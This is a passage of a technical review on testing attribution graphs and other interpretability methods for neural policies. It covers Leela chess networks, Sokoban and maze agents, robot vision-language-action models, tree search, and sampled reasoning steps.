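Lin and colleagues describe several other positions in which BT4 chooses correctly. In one, White forces mate in two by giving up a knight with Ng6+. The graph shows that Black's pawn on h7 covers g6, and it includes a group of features on h4, where a rook will give mate on the next move. Attention features, including one in layer 14, carry this information from h4 back to g6, which fits the evidence of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in the older network. The graph has a similar structure in a defensive position where the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7. A layer 13 feature marks h7 as a square that a knight could defend, and a layer 14 feature carries this information to the square the knight has to move to. In a third position, the graph for Qc4+ includes both an attack along a diagonal and the opponent's own threat of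 mate, which the move also stops. Lin and colleagues don't report masking or copying experiments for these positions, as they do for the main case, so the descriptions rely more on the names of the features.

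## Testing whether a graph is right

An attribution graph can mislead in three ways. The sparse substitutes may not behave like the policy they replace. The graph may fail to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the original policy. Even if the graph is accurate, the analyst's explanation may be only one of several that fit it. Passing a test for one of these problems is little evidence against the other two.

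### Does the replacement play like the policy?

The direct test is to put all 30 substitutes into BT4 at once and compare its move probabilities and value estimates with the original's over a few thousand positions. Lin and colleagues measured reconstruction one module at a time, so the result of this test is unknown.

A high rate of agreement on the top move could still be misleading, because many positions have one obvious move, such as a recapture. The comparison needs a baseline, and the 390,000-parameter Leela network that Jenner and colleagues used as an example of a weak player would serve well. If the replacement agrees with BT4 no more often than this tiny network does, it has missed whatever makes BT4 strong. The most informative positions are those where BT4 plays the right move and the tiny network doesn't.

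The researcher can also remove one pawn and check whether the log-odds of each candidate move shift by the same amount in BT4 and in the replacement model. This check is useful because a transcoder can reproduce an output well and still respond wrongly when part of its input changes, as the measurements on Gemma 3 suggested.

### Predicting an intervention

Lin and colleagues used feature removals to choose a graph's nodes, so repeating those removals can't test the graph. A fair test needs interventions that weren't used to build it, such as removing several features together, blocking the attention between two squares, or changing the board.

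The researcher should write down the prediction before running the test, including what should stay the same. In the graph for Ng6+, a layer 14 feature carries information about a coming rook mate from the h4 square back to g6. The researcher could predict that blocking this feature's attention from g6 to h4 will lower the log-odds of Ng6+ by at least 0.5, while blocking its attention to a square that plays no part in the combination will lower them by less than 0.1. These thresholds are invented, but with any thresholds fixed in advance, the researcher can't count every result as a success.

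A large effect means little without a comparison, because almost any disturbance in the right place will change the move. The control features should match the chosen feature in three respects:

- **Layer.** A disturbance in an early layer passes through more of the network, which can amplify it or compensate for it.
- **Square.** Near the end of the network, features on the move's own two squares have far more influence on it than features elsewhere.
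- **Size.** A feature that writes a longer vector disturbs the network more, whatever it represents.

This control is easy to run on BT4. Every feature has up to 29 active neighbours from the same substitute on the same square, some of them of similar size, and Lin and colleagues' algorithm already removes each in turn. The comparison has to use new positions, because the feature was chosen for having a larger effect than its neighbours in the original position.

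Sandmann and colleagues provide a good model for this kind of test. They computed their steering direction, which reduces the weight on the opponent's threats, from ordinary play, not puzzles. They then chose the steering strength on a random half of 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. They put fifty random directions through the same procedure, including the choice of the best strength, so their direction's advantage can't come from having more chances to find a good setting.

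### States the network never meets

Interventions can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the feature for the player's own pawns was active on every square with such a pawn and on no others, so removing it from g2 while the pawn is still there creates a combination that BT4 has probably never processed. The feature for an enemy rook's coverage fitted its rule in 99.3% of sampled activations, so copying it to a square that the rook doesn't cover is almost as unnatural. The network's response may show how it handles a contradiction rather than how it uses the information.

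Zeroing an attention weight causes a different problem, because it may shrink the head's whole output. The weights for a receiving square normally add up to 1, but after the intervention they add up to less.

A common remedy is resampling, which replaces an activation with its value from another, randomly chosen board instead of setting it to zero. This helps most with quantities that are rarely zero, such as the output of an attention head. It makes less difference for a sparse feature, which is zero on most boards anyway. In the g2 case, the contradiction arises because other activations still represent the pawn, so it is better to replace the square's entire vector with one from a board without the pawn. Repeating this with many boards shows how much the result depends on which replacement is used.

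The cleanest option is to change the board and run the network normally. The network's activations are then consistent with each other, but the new position may have a different best move. Activation patching combines changing the board with intervening on activations. The researcher runs the network on an original and an altered board, then copies activations from the altered run into the original run, one location at a time. The network computed each copied activation on a real input, but its combination with the other activations may still be unusual.

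Jenner and colleagues chose their altered boards with some care. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square, and discarded illegal positions. They then applied these filters:

1. The strong network must give the formerly best move a probability below 10%.
2. The log-odds that the tiny network gives that move must not fall by more than 0.2.
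3. The position must not become much better for the player, since a new opportunity such as a free queen could explain the change.
4. Among the boards that remain, they kept the one that changed the tiny network's move probabilities least.

The result is a small change that refutes the move for a reason a weak player would miss. The findings therefore apply to subtle tactical differences of this kind and may not hold for play in general.

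Another difficulty is that Leela's input includes the previous seven boards, so deleting a pawn from only the current board describes a game that could not have happened. Jenner and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning their network to ignore the history, with no loss of strength. Lin and colleagues don't explain how they handled the history when they removed the pawn on g2.

### Does another explanation fit as well?

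Suppose a feature is active whenever a knight can fork the king and queen, and an analyst labels it "fork". In most of the examples, the fork is also a knight move and the best move on the board. Other kinds of position are needed to separate these explanations:

| Position | If it represents forks | If it represents knight moves | If it represents the best move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight fork that wins the queen | Active | Active | Active |
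| Strong knight move without a fork | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Knight fork that loses the knight | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Strong bishop move | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

More examples of the first kind would make the label look better supported without ruling out either alternative. To test an explanation of a whole graph, the analyst should likewise list the plausible rival explanations, find positions where they predict different results, and select those positions by a rule before looking at any activations.

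Researchers have neglected to test explanations of agents before. In the late 2010s, they often explained how agents play Atari video games using saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a screen that most influence an agent's action. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed the practice and concluded that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. For three types of map, they turned such explanations into hypotheses and tested them by changing the game. They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite the review as finding that researchers had verified only 7% of their claims by experiment.

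An attribution graph is more specific than a heat map, so an experiment can contradict it in more places. But the extra detail also gives the analyst more material for a convincing story. Most of the Leela graphs were published without intervention tests.

The CoinRun researchers gave an early answer to the criticism by removing features and counting the resulting failures over 10,000 levels. Selder and colleagues instead add up the saliency on each object in the game, average it over a fixed set of inputs, and compare the resulting profiles with behaviour. In one experiment, they trained agents on versions of Pong with a second ball that either earned a reward when hit or earned none. They then tested 20 agents in trials where the paddle could reach only one of the two balls, and swapped the balls' colours to check whether the agents were just following a colour. In Breakout, they recoloured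 the bricks and, as a control, the score display and the wall above, which changed a similar number of pixels.

Selder and colleagues report that the profiles correspond to measurable differences in behaviour. This supports using saliency as a guide to what an agent generally relies on. It doesn't show that a map of a single frame explains a single action, which is what an attribution graph is meant to explain.

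### How separate are the pathways for two moves?

Lin and colleagues compute three statistics across multiple positions, using the graphs of BT4's two most probable moves. They conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel, with largely separate features for each.

The 7% figure for the top two moves is a measure of path overlap, which is the number of features in both top-100 sets divided by the number in either. The researchers grouped positions by the difference between the two moves' probabilities. The last column is calculated from their averages and is approximate.

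| Positions | Difference in probability | Overlap | Features shared, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Any | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident | At least 0.8 | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused | At most 0.2 | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves from the same square | Not specified | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly sampled features | None | 0.17% | 0.3 |

Path cohesion is the average effect that removing a feature has on a later one in the same move's set, as a fraction of the later feature's activation. Path coupling is the same average for pairs with one feature from each move's set. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%.

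These differences are large, but the method would produce some of them even if BT4 didn't treat moves separately. If the ranking favours features that raise a move's probability, as seems likely from the low figures, a shared feature has to raise the probability of both moves at the expense of all the others. In a confident position where the first move gets 90%, the second 5% and the rest 5%, a shared feature can have taken only a few points from the rest. If the split is 35%, 30% and 35%, there is much more to take. Overlap would therefore be lower in confident positions even if the network computed its moves in the same way in both kinds of position.

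The policy head also makes the sets overlap less. Because it reads only a move's two squares, moves with no square in common draw on different parts of the board in the last layers. Moves that start from the same square have the highest overlap. Lin and colleagues don't specify whether the same feature on two squares counts once or twice. If it counts twice, a feature for a bishop's reach that supports one move on h7 and another on d7 appears as two unrelated features, even though the network does the same thing on both squares.

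Lin and colleagues also find that the influential features increasingly concentrate on the move's two squares, which account for nearly all of the effect by the last layer. They note that this is consistent with the design of the policy head. The gradual concentration in earlier layers is more informative than the last-layer result, which is nearly inevitable because features on other squares can change the move's probability there only by changing the logits of other moves.

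Selection also affects cohesion. Choosing features for their effect on one move favours features that affect one another, because an early feature can influence the move only by changing something later that influences it. Many of the chosen features probably also share a square, where information passes along the residual stream without attention.

The coupling figure for confident positions has two further weaknesses. When the two moves' probabilities differ by at least 0.8, the second move's probability can't exceed 10%, well below the 25% that Lin and colleagues use elsewhere to avoid noise. Also, if the average uses signed values, strong support and strong suppression between the two sets could cancel and leave a figure near zero.

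The random baseline doesn't address any of this, because it samples features without regard to their effect on a move. A better control would use illegal moves, which the policy head also scores. Researchers could pick two illegal moves, rank features by their effect on each move's logit, and calculate the same three statistics. They would have to rank features for the legal moves by logit too, since an illegal move has no probability, and match the legal and illegal pairs for distance and for the pieces involved. If the illegal moves had equally separate pathways, the published figures would reflect the policy head and the selection method. Greater separation between legal moves would support Lin and colleagues' interpretation.

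### Look-ahead found by other methods

Independent evidence is valuable because it doesn't share these weaknesses. Jenner and colleagues studied an older Leela network with 109 million parameters without using sparse features. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and the tiny one did not. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second.

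Three experiments suggest that the square where the third move will land matters to the choice of first move. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered them by an average of 0.55. This control is demanding because it compares one square chosen in advance with the most damaging of about 61.

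They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Zeroing that single attention weight lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Probes trained on the real network predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy with random weights.

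The results are less general than they may appear. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. This is true of only 47% of the original puzzles. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles, and the comparison reverses for the head in layer 12, where the other 4,095 weights matter more than the single one.

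In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined this dependence in the same network by grouping puzzles according to which moves end on the same square. The layer 12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had first moved to and the player then moved elsewhere, especially if the line ended in checkmate. No single head had a strong effect when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

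Cruz also extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were weak but better than on a random network. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. This suggests that the network evaluates more than one continuation, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or recognises sophisticated patterns.

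Lin and colleagues' graph for Ng6+ agrees with this work, but it adds less independent support than it seems to, because Jenner and colleagues' main example has the same moves. In both, a knight goes to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. If it is the same puzzle, the graph shows that another method gives a similar answer in a newer network, on a position where the researchers already knew what to look for.

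### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Sandmann and colleagues repeated these experiments on their 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move loses first place before the output, and still found look-ahead. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and the probes reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Zeroing the same single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other weights together.

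So the mechanism was working, but it raised the probability of a move that the network didn't choose. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so only the final MLP could have displaced it. The value head gave a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the chosen one in 97.0% of cases.

An attribution graph of the correct move in one of these puzzles could accurately show the coming mate, the attention that carries information about it back, and the support it gives to the first move, even though the network plays a different move. To predict the action, the graph also has to include whatever favours the alternatives, for instance by tracing the difference between two logits.

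Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failure to a learned preference for safe play, and their steering experiment supports this. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Perhaps steering makes the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because so many of them reward sacrifices and checks. Both explanations could be partly true. Steering the network in positions where a quiet move is best would show how much steering worsens its play there.

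### A known circuit in GPT-2

None of these tests shows whether the method would find the right mechanism if one existed. Researchers can check this with a positive control, by applying the method to a network they already understand.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a known mechanism in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had identified MLP neurons that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the starting year.

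The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and drew a graph for the 1711 prompt. They took the 16 features with the strongest effects on each of the ten most likely outputs. Then they varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and recorded which outputs each feature supported.

The match was partial. The graph contained features that favoured larger numbers, but the strongest one for the output "18" hardly depended on the starting year. It supported outputs above 12, and especially above 60, even when the war had started in 1790. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was 11. A third feature, among the 14 most influential out of 137, supported small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones.

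On the original prompt alone, "supports numbers above 12" and "supports numbers above the starting year" are almost indistinguishable, so an analyst who used only that prompt could easily have misnamed the first feature. Goodfire selected features from one prompt and suggests that combining many, as the earlier study did, might produce a cleaner circuit. The transcoder may also be part of the problem, since its token accuracy was only 59%. A stricter control would set a passing score in advance, because without one a partial match can be counted as either a success or a failure.

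The older Leela network would allow a similar control for policies. Researchers could train sparse substitutes for it and draw graphs without telling the analysts which puzzles depend on the known attention weight in layer 12. In puzzles where zeroing that weight sharply reduces the correct move's log-odds, the graph should show a strong connection at that layer between the two squares the weight links. In puzzles where zeroing it has no effect, that connection should be weak or absent.

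## Policies that use memory, pixels, search or many steps

A standard attribution graph covers one forward pass. This suits BT4, which takes the whole board as input and processes one position at a time. Most agents act many times, and each action changes the next observation. A feature can therefore affect a later decision through the environment, and a graph of a single pass won't show that effect.

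### Small effects that decide an episode

In this invented example, an agent stands at a fork. Both routes end at the same locked door, but only the left one passes a key. A feature for "key on the left" adds 0.2 to the logit for going left.

| | Logit of left | Logit of right | First action | At the door | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature present | 2.1 | 2.0 | Left | Opens it with the key | 1 |
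| Feature removed | 1.9 | 2.0 | Right | Has no key | 0 |

The agent's success depends on the feature for seeing the key, but that feature supplies less than a tenth of the logit for left, so pruning could easily delete it. A graph of the second step would trace the action "open" back to "holding a key" and stop there, because the feature for seeing the key was active in an earlier pass.

The example assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest logit. If it samples from its probabilities instead, removing the feature only lowers the chance of going left from 52.5% to 47.5%. Small effects can still add up over an episode. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each step survives 50 steps 61% of the time, but lowering that chance to 97% reduces survival to 22%.

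To measure such effects, a researcher has to run whole episodes with the feature removed and compare their returns with those of normal episodes from the same starting states. Removing the feature at one step shows how much that decision mattered, while removing it at every step shows how much the agent relies on it overall. If the agent has a memory, it also helps to replay the observations from a normal episode while the feature is removed. Because the observations are the same, any change in later actions must come from inside the network.

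Because episodes vary a lot, reliably detecting the five-point drop above takes about 1,600 episodes with the feature and 1,600 without it, although using the same random numbers in both sets can reduce this. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) requires closed-loop testing for robot policies. A feature counts as a mechanism only if intervening on it has the same effect when the robot performs the task.

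Researchers can also keep the usual graph and choose a target that covers several steps. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, score a path through a maze by the geometric mean of the probabilities of its actions. The logarithm of this score is an average over the path's n steps:

ln(path score) = (1/n) Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

In a predictable maze, the observations along a given path are known in advance, so one could draw a graph for each step, with ln π(aₜ | sₜ) as the target, and average the attributions. The average would explain the agent's preference for that path but not what it would do after leaving it. There seems to be no published sparse-feature graph that spans several steps of an episode, for any kind of policy.

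### Unrolling a network with memory

At each step t, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state hₜ from the previous state hₜ₋₁ and the current observation xₜ. To trace an action back to an earlier observation, the researcher unrolls the network by drawing one copy for each step and connecting each copy's hidden state to the next copy. The result is a deep network without loops, so the usual methods for computing edges apply.

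The graph grows with the length of the episode. If pruning leaves 200 features per step, a 50-step episode gives 10,000 nodes. A graph of total effects could then have about 50 million edges, because any feature can affect any later one. A graph of direct effects could have about 3 million if the researcher breaks the memory into features at every step, so that no edge can skip a step.

Many recurrent networks also control their memory with gates, which are computed numbers that multiply other quantities:

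new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

Freezing the gates makes this update linear, just as freezing attention patterns does in a transformer. The graph then shows what the network remembered but not why it kept some information and discarded the rest. With a forget gate of 0.9, about 12% of the original content remains after 20 updates. When memories fade this fast, the researcher can unroll only the recent updates and represent everything earlier as one unexplained node.

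Some transformers instead use attention to retrieve information from earlier steps. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* used patching on a small Decision Transformer to show information moving to the current step from the one observation that contained an instruction, but it does not describe a full circuit. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) comes closer by applying transcoders and circuit tracing to the memory of language-model agents, but these agents produce text. An equivalent graph for a recurrent game or robot policy does not seem to exist.

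### Plans in a Sokoban network

A good test for such a graph would be a recurrent policy that researchers already understand. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a model of the game or a search program.

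It has three convolutional layers with memory and runs them three times before each action. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of a plan, which they call path channels. If a "box right" channel is active on a square, a box that reaches that square will get pushed right.

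The network builds its plan as follows:

1. The input layers activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, the plan-extension kernels, lengthen these paths by about a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so another path can replace it.
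4. If two directions compete on a square, their channels suppress each other until one wins.

Other channels extract the next action from the plan and copy it across the board, where the output head can read it. Separate channels store long-term plans. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, these channels store the second push until the first is over.

To test the labels, the researchers edited channels to make the agent take a different action. They measured the success rate over 10,000 transitions and compared it with that of edits based on linear probes from earlier work.

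| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Next-action channels copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not filter out the other cases.

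The researchers also erased what channels had stored from earlier steps while letting them respond to recent input. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%. This is strong evidence that the path channels store most of the plan. The 10.5% drop shows that the other channels also contribute, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of them.

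An unrolled graph of the next action should recover the chains of path activations from the boxes and targets and the suppression between competing directions. A graph of one time step could miss the competition. In one level with two equally good routes, both plans were active in the first time step and the network settled on one in the second, so a graph of a later step would show only the chosen plan. A method that drops negative edges would miss the competition even in an unrolled graph.

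The kernels are the same for every square and every level, so understanding them helps to predict what the network will do in new situations, which no single graph can do. The agent trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied the plan-extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilises longer paths. They showed this on only one level, but they found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks with different random starts.

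Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the value head estimates the remaining penalty by counting active squares in the path channels. Each step in Sokoban loses 0.1 points, so a longer plan should have a lower value. Tracing the value estimate would test this directly. If they are right, the graph should contain many small contributions spread along the planned route, a pattern that pruning tends to remove.

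### From tokens to image positions

In a convolutional network, positions in the image replace tokens. A node is a channel, or a sparse feature made from several channels, at one position. Kernels move information between positions by combining each position with its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere.

Some edges are easier to explain in a convolutional network than in a transformer, because kernel weights don't depend on the input and there is no attention pattern to freeze. The input still determines which units are switched on and, in networks with max-pooling, which of several neighbouring activations passes to the next layer. However, a 3×3 kernel moves information only one position per layer, so a connection between distant objects becomes a long chain of nodes.

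Mini and colleagues studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. After training, when the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese, out of 128 about halfway through the network.

They tested these channels by copying in activations from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at a chosen junction 40% of the time when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, and some other information. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

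Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location. An attribution graph with only these channels would be incomplete.

In another convolutional agent, how strongly a channel activates can matter as much as whether it activates. The agent plays Heist, a game in which it collects blue, green and red keys in order before reaching a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths. Without intervention, the agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it collect the green key first 94% of the time.

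Strong negative activations seem to mark the areas the agent still has to visit and to rise towards zero as it collects each object. When the researchers set the activations in some areas to zero, the agent avoided those areas. This is a problem for methods that measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero, because here zero means roughly "nothing left to do in this area". Sparse autoencoders preserved almost all of the agent's performance, but they didn't separate the objects either. Their features had the same mixed responses as the original channels.

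The number of positions also makes image graphs large. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces transcoder features in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Its graphs have about 10,000 nodes when each feature has a separate node at each position. Merging each feature's positions into one node cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and preserves the total attribution, but it can hide positive and negative effects that cancel. In a maze, merging would also combine cheese on the left with cheese on the right, even though the action depends on which side the cheese is on. Each merged node keeps a map of where its feature was active, so the researcher can split it again.

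*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents attribution graphs for models that take images as input but produce text. For convolutional policies, published work still examines channels or features at particular layers, as in the CoinRun study, and no full sparse-feature graph seems to be available.

### Robots and continuous actions

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) trains sparse autoencoders on three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It traces features but not the edges between them.

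The MIND system names a feature only if it matches a predefined concept, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and the match holds in episodes not used to choose the name. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, these features can help distinguish a decision to close too early from an error in locating the bowl. MIND reports the first if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not.

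The researchers also fixed features at high values during whole simulated episodes. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps with the named movement rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions had little effect. In another model, π0.5, the features affected movement along the correct axis but in the wrong direction. Fixing the +x feature at a high value reduced the share of steps along +x from 36% to 6%. A feature can therefore accurately predict the action it is named for and still make that action less likely when raised.

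MIND raises an alarm when the features depart from the pattern they usually follow in successful episodes. On π0.5 in simulation, it separated failures from successes about as well as a monitor that used the full activations (0.991 against 0.988, where 1 is perfect). It raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6% for the full-activation monitor. On a physical robot, the main monitors' results were too uncertain to rule out chance.

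The alarm is a weighted sum of features, so MIND can divide its score exactly among them. This explains the alarm, but not the robot's movement. It can show that an early decision to close the gripper distinguished a failed attempt, but not which earlier features led to that decision. MIND's written diagnosis also named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

A full graph would first need a target output. OpenVLA outputs actions as tokens, so each has a logit that could serve as the target. Models such as π0.5 instead output continuous movements, using flow matching. During training, the model receives a mixture of random noise x₀ and a demonstrated movement x₁, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, it starts from noise and follows its predictions.

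Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, reduce this output to one number by measuring its squared distance from the correct direction:

loss = ‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

They use this loss to find which layers respond to changes in the instruction. It reasonably measures how far a change disturbs the demonstrated movement, but it is less useful for explaining what the robot does. If the correct sideways speed is 1, predictions of 0.5 and 1.5 have the same loss even though one is too slow and the other too fast. The predicted speed in a chosen direction would be a better target for a graph, because it has a sign and doesn't require a demonstration.

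Wulff and Cangelosi also replaced a layer's activations and compared the effects with estimates from a single gradient. The two agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. Edges based on gradients may therefore be unreliable in π0.5, and researchers would need to check them by intervention. Flow matching uses several passes to produce one movement, so a graph of one pass covers only part of the decision. *DifFRACT* is probably the closest guide to handling this, but it applies to images. Apparently nobody has published a full sparse-feature graph of a robot policy.

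### When a search program makes the final choice

Leela normally chooses its moves by tree search, so a graph of BT4 explains what the network contributes to the search, not the move that Leela finally plays. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after it. N is the number of visits to the move, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. When the search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits.

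The g2 position shows how much this can matter. Without search, BT4 gives fxg7+ a higher probability than Qxh7+, which is checkmate. A search can score Qxh7+ as a certain win as soon as it tries the move, because the game ends there. The probabilities below are BT4's, and the other numbers are invented, with c set to 2 and 100 visits in total.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Exploration term | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
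| fxg7+ | 0.358 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Qxh7+ | 0.288 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

The search still favours the mate even though the network gives it a lower probability. The mistake Lin and colleagues diagnosed is real, but Leela would almost certainly not make it in a normal game.

To explain a move chosen by search, a researcher would need the record of the search as well as graphs of the network. The record shows which positions changed Q, and a graph of the value estimate could explain the most important evaluations. Since Q is an average, the researcher could also average the attributions over all the positions below a move. These averaged attributions hold only while the search tree stays fixed, because removing a feature can send the search to different positions. The direct test of a feature's effect is to remove it every time the search calls the network and see whether the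 most-visited move changes. No one seems to have published a sparse-feature graph of a decision made by network and search together.

### Attribution through sampled steps

Random sampling creates a different obstacle because gradients can't pass through discrete choices, such as the actions an agent samples or the tokens a language model samples in a chain of thought before answering. A small change in a logit either leaves the sampled choice unchanged or switches it to another.

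*Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* proposes a solution that reinforcement learning already uses for training. Each part of the network gets a dial z, where 1 means normal operation and 0 means that the part takes its value from an altered input. The score-function estimator then gives the effect of turning the dial on the average outcome R:

change in average R = average of [R × Σₜ (change in ln π(aₜ | sₜ))]

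The changes are per unit of z. The formula needs only the probabilities of the choices the model made, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the choices themselves or the environment. The proposal is to repeat the calculation at several settings between 0 and 1 and average the results, as in integrated gradients. Each setting needs new samples, because a partly altered model writes different chains of thought.

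The estimates can be very noisy. Take one choice in which the agent goes right 60% of the time, and a feature whose dial raises the log-odds of right by 0.2 per unit. If going right earns 1 and going left earns 0, the true effect is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves this effect unchanged but makes the individual estimates far more variable:

| Rewards (right, left) | Estimate after right | Estimate after left | Average | Standard deviation |
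| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| 101, 100 | 8.08 | −12 | 0.048 | 9.8 |

Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true effect takes about 70 samples in the first case and about 4 million in the second. Subtracting a typical reward from every outcome fixes this problem, but it doesn't remove the noise from long sequences, where every sampled choice adds a random term to the sum, even if the choice has nothing to do with the outcome. If the terms are similar in size, 1,000 choices need roughly 1,000 times as many samples as one.

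A commenter on the proposal worried that small changes early in a long chain could have effects too chaotic for this method to capture. The author replied that rerunning many samples with and without a component might give less noisy estimates. Rerunning needs a separate set of samples for every component, while the estimator can score all components from the same set. It may be best to use the estimator to choose candidates and then rerun episodes to check them.

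Even with enough samples, the method measures only how components affect the average outcome. It doesn't explain why a particular episode went as it did or, by itself, supply the edges between features at different steps. The author had not implemented it, and no published sparse-feature graph appears to use it for a chain of thought or a policy's episodes.
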